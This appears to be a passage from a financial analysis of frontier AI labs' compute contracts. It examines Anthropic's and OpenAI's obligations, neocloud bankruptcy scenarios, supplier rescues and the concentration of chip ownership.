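Anthropic's deal with SpaceXAI is much easier to end. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the deal is worth up to $120.5 billion and runs into 2029, but that from early 2027 either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. Once SpaceXAI has delivered all the capacity, the rent will be about $3.1 billion a month, close to the $3.3 billion a month that Anthropic averaged for all its compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

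SpaceX, a competitor, will therefore be able to withdraw, at three months' notice, capacity that costs nearly as much as all the compute Anthropic was using that summer. A replacement data center would take one to two years to build. SpaceX would lose about $37 billion a year in rent by canceling, so it has a strong reason not to cancel unless it needs the chips for its own models or finds a tenant who will pay more. If demand fell, Anthropic could use the same clause to stop paying.

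Anthropic's agreement to buy more TPU capacity for delivery between 2028 and 2031 resembles an option. Zinner reports an estimated cost of $125 billion to $150 billion, which depends partly on how much capacity suppliers deliver and whether they meet certain conditions. The agreement gives Anthropic a place in the queue for 2028 but no chips during a 2027 shortage.

### Five labs compared

Two labs account for most of the rented compute. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026) counts $730.4 billion of signed contracts for OpenAI and $671.5 billion for Anthropic. The table compares each company's obligations with its yearly revenue, which is annualized November 2026 revenue for OpenAI, four times third-quarter revenue for Anthropic, and 2025 revenue for Alphabet and Meta.

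| Lab | Who owns its chips | Main suppliers | Obligations against yearly revenue | Who backs them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Mostly cloud companies | Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon | $730 billion of compute contracts, about 15 times revenue of $50 billion | Nvidia, for part of the Ohio leases |
| Anthropic | Cloud companies, SpaceX and chip-leasing companies | Google, Amazon, Microsoft, SpaceX, Broadcom | $672 billion of compute contracts, about 10 times revenue of $68 billion | Broadcom, for some chip-leasing debt |
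| Google DeepMind | Its parent, Alphabet | Google itself, with Broadcom helping to design the chips | $707 billion of purchase contracts of all kinds, under twice revenue of about $400 billion | Alphabet |
| Meta | Mostly Meta | Nvidia and several cloud companies | $65 billion of compute contracts, about a third of revenue of about $200 billion | Meta |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | Its parent, SpaceX | Nvidia | No comparable total, but Anthropic's rent could bring in $37 billion a year | SpaceX |

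The obligations aren't strictly comparable. Alphabet's include energy and content, while Meta's exclude the chips and buildings it buys for itself. Anthropic's ratio also looks better than it should compared with OpenAI's, because Anthropic counts the full value of sales through partners as revenue. Even so, OpenAI and Anthropic have committed to spend many times their yearly revenue, while Alphabet and Meta can pay for compute with advertising income.

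Estimates of Anthropic's commitments range from $567 billion to $900.9 billion. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives the lower figure, which leaves out leases. The higher figure, which AIStockWire takes from the November 10 filing, includes $451.2 billion of future payments on leases that hadn't begun by September 30. Some of those leases depend on the landlord getting permits or financing, so a credit crunch could reduce both the total and the compute Anthropic receives.

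Anthropic has enough cash to cover its bills for now. Sean reports that it had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments on September 30, and that $69.8 billion of its commitments fall due in the following year. It then planned to sell about 801 million new shares, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). At the final price of $83 a share, the sale would raise about $66 billion before fees.

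Together that makes about $198 billion. Suppose Anthropic's revenue stayed at $68 billion a year while its compute bill rose to $150 billion. The $82 billion annual gap would use up the cash in less than two and a half years, and salaries and other costs would shorten that. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, thinks Anthropic's annual revenue has to reach hundreds of billions of dollars for the company to recoup its commitments.

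OpenAI's position is harder to judge because it has no public filing of its own. AIStockWire found nothing in suppliers' filings or company announcements about whether OpenAI could cancel $688 billion of its contracts. OpenAI also spent about twice its revenue in the third quarter, so it depends more than Anthropic does on raising new money.

AIStockWire's figures imply that Oracle accounts for about 41% of OpenAI's contracts, Microsoft for 34%, Amazon for 19%, and CoreWeave and the chipmaker Cerebras together for the other 6%. Trouble at Oracle would therefore threaten about seven times as much of OpenAI's contracted compute as trouble at both CoreWeave and Cerebras. Oracle's credit spread in late November implied up to an 11% chance of default within two years. All of Oracle's contracts on the list are with OpenAI, so if either company failed, the other could fail too.

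Even for Anthropic, outsiders can't easily trace all these connections. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and found 18 relationships, but both sides had named each other in only four. For example, Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion to the cloud company Akamai but doesn't name it in the prospectus.

### A neocloud fails while its tenant can pay

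Of the companies that rent hardware to frontier labs, neoclouds are probably the most likely to fail. Jeffrey Moerdler, a data center lawyer, told Bisnow that they sign 15-year building leases while their customers commit for three years at most. But no major company that specializes in AI data centers had filed for bankruptcy by May 2026, according to Compute Law Blog's *Distressed AI data centers and bankruptcy*, so courts have not yet applied the bankruptcy rules to one.

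Suppose a lab rents 100,000 chips from a neocloud at $2 an hour each, or about $1.75 billion a year, and always pays on time. The neocloud then misses a payment on the loan it used to buy the chips. The table shows what could happen under US law, with rough estimates of the interruption to the lab's access.

| Stage | Who controls the chips | Interruption for the lab |
|---|---|---|
| The neocloud negotiates with its lenders | The neocloud | None |
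| Lenders seize the chips before a bankruptcy filing | The lenders, or an operator they hire | None if the chips stay in place, about three months or more if they move |
| The neocloud files for bankruptcy | The neocloud, supervised by a court | None if it can pay for power and staff, otherwise days or weeks |
| The court approves a sale | The buyer | Little if the buyer takes over the lab's contract, permanent if it doesn't |

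The three-month estimate uses Epoch AI's assumption that a chip starts operating one quarter after its sale. The delay would be longer if no other building had enough power.

If the neocloud files for bankruptcy, the lab gets some protection, because lenders then need the court's permission to take the chips. The neocloud also has good reason to keep serving a customer who pays, though it may need a new loan to cover its running costs. In February 2026, NFN8, a small bitcoin-mining company in bankruptcy, borrowed $2.75 million and kept limited operations going while it looked for a buyer, according to Ultramining's *Bitcoin Miner NFN8 Files for Chapter 11 Bankruptcy* (2026). A large AI site would need far more money, but it would have a tenant paying $1.75 billion a year.

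The sale is more dangerous for the lab. According to Compute Law Blog, it can take only 30 to 90 days, and the buyer can get the assets free of earlier claims. The buyer can usually choose which customer contracts to take over, so the lab's access depends on how its rent compares with market rates.

If the market rent has fallen to $1.50 an hour, the lab is paying $438 million a year more than a new tenant would, and any buyer will want to keep the contract. If the market rent has risen to $3, a buyer could earn $876 million a year more by finding a new tenant. The lab could claim damages, but it would have to share what was left with other unsecured creditors. With three years left on the contract, it might claim $2.6 billion and, at a 20% recovery, get back about $530 million.

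A frontier lab's access to hardware is least secure if a single badly run neocloud fails while compute is scarce. The risk is lowest in a general slump, when the lab is paying above the market rate for compute.

If its supplier goes bankrupt, a lab that leases chips is in a stronger position than one that buys a cloud service, because the cloud customer has no chips to keep. In a 2019 ruling, the US Supreme Court gave the example of a bankrupt dealer that had leased a photocopier to a law firm and promised to service it. The dealer can stop servicing the copier, but it can't take it back while the firm keeps paying. By the same reasoning, a lab with leased chips in its own data center could probably keep using them but would have to find someone else to maintain them.

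The lab's access also depends on two details of the neocloud's financing. If a separate subsidiary owns the chips and holds the lab's contract, the subsidiary can stay out of bankruptcy when the parent company fails, although it may still need the parent's staff and software. The lab can also ask the lenders to agree in advance to honor its contract if they take over. Property lenders often make this promise to tenants, and it would be better evidence of secure access than the size of the contract.

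The damage to the lab also depends on how much of its compute came from the neocloud. A lab that got 10% of its compute there loses 1.6% of a year's compute if service stops for 60 days, and 10% if finding replacement chips takes a year.

### A lab can't pay while its data center is sound

In the opposite case, the chips are running but the lab has run out of money. The cloud company controls the chips throughout. Before any bankruptcy, it can usually suspend service after giving notice, so the lab could lose access to them within weeks.

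A default can also make a lab's other debts due. Anthropic has committed $125.2 billion to a five-year lease of TPU capacity, and Broadcom, which helps Google design TPUs, has agreed to lend it up to $42 billion toward the rent. Anthropic warned that certain defaults could make much of its lease bill due immediately and also limit its use of the loan, according to *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, a Reuters report published by KSL. Anthropic could then owe much of the rent at once without the full loan to help pay it.

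The loan also becomes more expensive when Anthropic is in trouble. The interest rate is normally 9%, but rises to 13% on notes issued during what the agreement calls a breach period, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Broadcom adds the interest to the debt every quarter, so after five years a $10 billion note would grow to $15.6 billion at 9% and $19.0 billion at 13%.

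If the lab filed for bankruptcy, its suppliers generally couldn't stop serving it over old unpaid bills while it decided which contracts to keep, but it would have to pay for what it used after filing. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate of spending, that would cost $3.3 billion a month. Few lenders could provide that much to a bankrupt company, so the lab would probably have to shrink quickly or get help from its suppliers.

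Bankruptcy could also free the lab from contracts it no longer wanted. The lab could reject an expensive take-or-pay contract and keep a cheaper one if it paid what it owed on the cheaper one and showed that it could keep paying. US law gives it 120 days to decide whether to keep a building lease, and a court can add 90 more. A lab with some cash left might therefore come out of bankruptcy with less compute but more secure access to what remained.

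The law also limits how much a landlord can claim for the remaining years of a rejected building lease. On a 20-year lease at $1 billion a year, the limit is about $3 billion, plus any rent already owed. The limit generally doesn't protect a guarantor that isn't bankrupt, which gives developers another reason to want a company like Nvidia to guarantee a lab's lease.

A bankrupt lab might not have time to reorganize, because its customers could switch to another company's model the same day, whereas a bankrupt neocloud can count on a tenant with a long contract. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay for what they use, and that many of them can cut back or leave with little or no notice.

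If the lab lost its contracts, the owner would try to rent the chips to someone else. McKinsey's *The evolution of neoclouds and their next moves* argues that any credible provider with working chips can expect to find buyers. That assumes demand keeps growing steeply. In a slump the chips might sit idle for months, so the owner might let the lab keep using them at a lower rent.

Some of the chips that labs lease would have very few other possible users. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that a company that bought TPUs and leases them to Anthropic carries about $35 billion of debt, of which Broadcom guarantees $29 billion. If Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom's guarantee would protect most of the lenders but wouldn't entitle Anthropic to keep the chips. The most likely new user would be Google, which already runs its own models on TPUs.

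### Would suppliers rescue a lab or leave together?

Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that labs are fragile because their cloud providers are also their investors. Grogan calls this dependence "an existential structural condition" and predicts that the circular financing behind labs' valuations will collapse. Supporters of these arrangements can reply that a supplier with shares, loans and future sales at stake has more reason than a bank to keep a lab in business.

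Anthropic's contracts give some support to the fear that suppliers would withdraw together. Google has offered it up to $20 billion more, but Zinner reports that Google can defer money tied to revenue targets if Anthropic misses them. Amazon's additional $15 billion becomes available as Anthropic meets compute capacity milestones. Broadcom's $42 billion depends on Anthropic not defaulting. If Anthropic's revenue fell short and it had to delay new data centers, it could lose access to all three at about the same time.

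But these promises add up to only $77 billion, less than Anthropic already holds in cash and short-term investments. Suppliers can't take back money they have already paid for shares. Anthropic's quarterly revenue has also more than tripled since Grogan's paper came out in March 2026. The paper's argument fits a lab that has to raise money every year better than one that already holds enough to cover nearly two years of compute payments.

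A supplier can have a financial reason to rescue a lab even when the lab may not repay the loan. Suppose a lab will fail without a $10 billion loan and has a 60% chance of surviving with it. If the lab survives, it repays the loan, and its supplier earns $8 billion on new orders and avoids paying $5 billion on a guarantee. The supplier should lend, because its expected gain of $7.8 billion (60% of $13 billion) exceeds its expected loss of $4 billion (40% of $10 billion).

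If chips are scarce, other customers will buy whatever the lab doesn't, so the supplier won't lose the $8 billion if the lab fails. The expected gain from the loan then falls to $3 billion, and the supplier should let the lab fail. In a glut, the orders are worth saving, but the lab is less likely to survive. The loan makes sense only if the lab's chance of survival is above 43%, and an industry-wide slump could easily push it below that.

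A supplier will probably rescue a lab that has a temporary problem other labs don't share, such as a disappointing model or a late funding round. It is less likely to do so when several labs are in trouble for the same reason, because each loan is riskier and the labs all need money at once. Supplier backing therefore makes isolated failures less common, but the failures that still happen are more likely to involve several labs.

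A cloud company that develops its own models can also take the capacity for itself. When OpenAI gave up its planned expansion at Abilene, Microsoft agreed to take the neighboring 900 megawatts, although it owned about 27% of OpenAI. OpenAI said it preferred other sites, so Microsoft wasn't refusing to rescue it, but owning a stake in a lab clearly doesn't stop a cloud company from using the space itself.

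A rescuer also takes a legal risk if it asks for too much control. Compute Law Blog explains that a court can move a lender's claim behind those of other creditors if the lender used control over the borrower to gain an unfair advantage. The Winstar ruling, which made Lucent repay $188.2 million, shows a similar risk. A supplier might therefore prefer to buy shares or cut the rent rather than lend money and give the borrower orders.

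### Several kinds of chip and exclusive deals

Anthropic runs its models on Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips, and processors from Nvidia and AMD. Forlini reports that Anthropic spent years building software that assigns jobs to chips. If one supplier withdrew, Anthropic could move its most important work to the others.

That flexibility doesn't create spare capacity. A lab that gets a quarter of its compute from each of four suppliers still loses a quarter when one leaves. It can choose which work to stop, while a lab whose models run on only one kind of chip may have to stop whatever was running on the lost machines. TSMC makes the main processors for all four kinds of chip, so a problem at its factories would affect them all.

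Exclusive deals make it harder for labs to switch suppliers. The Ohio site can host almost nothing but Nvidia equipment, so OpenAI couldn't easily fill it with AMD chips if Nvidia's were late. Anthropic can use Broadcom's loan only to pay rent on equipment it leases from Broadcom, and Rijo quotes a clause ruling out any payment in cash. Anthropic therefore couldn't use the loan to rent Nvidia chips in an emergency, even if they were cheaper.

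Exclusivity can also give a supplier more reason to keep serving a customer. Broadcom expects Anthropic to be its largest compute customer in 2027, so losing Anthropic would hurt Broadcom's sales. This protects Anthropic's supply as long as Broadcom has no other buyer for that much capacity.

### Who would own the chips after a bust

A bust would probably leave more of the world's compute with companies that can pay for it from other earnings. Compute Law Blog points out that the likely buyers of a failed data center are a few hyperscalers, which can wait until the price is low. The smallest neoclouds would probably fail first. Burch and Margulies (2026) describe new entrants such as the shoemaker Allbirds. Those failures alone would change little, because most AI compute comes from hyperscalers and established neoclouds.

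Ownership of AI compute could become more concentrated even if nobody bought a second-hand chip. Five large companies owned about 71% of it at the end of 2025. Suppose the world has 100 units of compute, all owners retire a fifth of their chips each year, and only those five companies can afford new ones. If the five together add 40 units a year, their share rises to 81% after one year and 86% after two.

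Labs could still rent those chips, so ownership would become more concentrated than use. But they would have fewer companies to rent from, and several of those companies sell competing models. According to Forlini, Anthropic warned investors that its cloud suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs". Google DeepMind's parent, by contrast, could decide how much capacity to keep for DeepMind and how much to rent to rivals.

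If the bust came because people stopped paying for AI, hyperscalers would have idle chips of their own, and a lab with cash could get good terms from them. Anthropic's reserves would buy more compute in that market, while OpenAI would first need to find investors.

Anthropic is using a program called Anthropic Direct to try to depend less on its competitors. Partners find the sites and run the data centers, and Anthropic leases the compute from them. This gives Anthropic more control over its hardware than an ordinary cloud contract does, and reduces the risk that a rival will take its chips. But it also adds large fixed rents, which increase the risk that Anthropic won't be able to pay for the chips.
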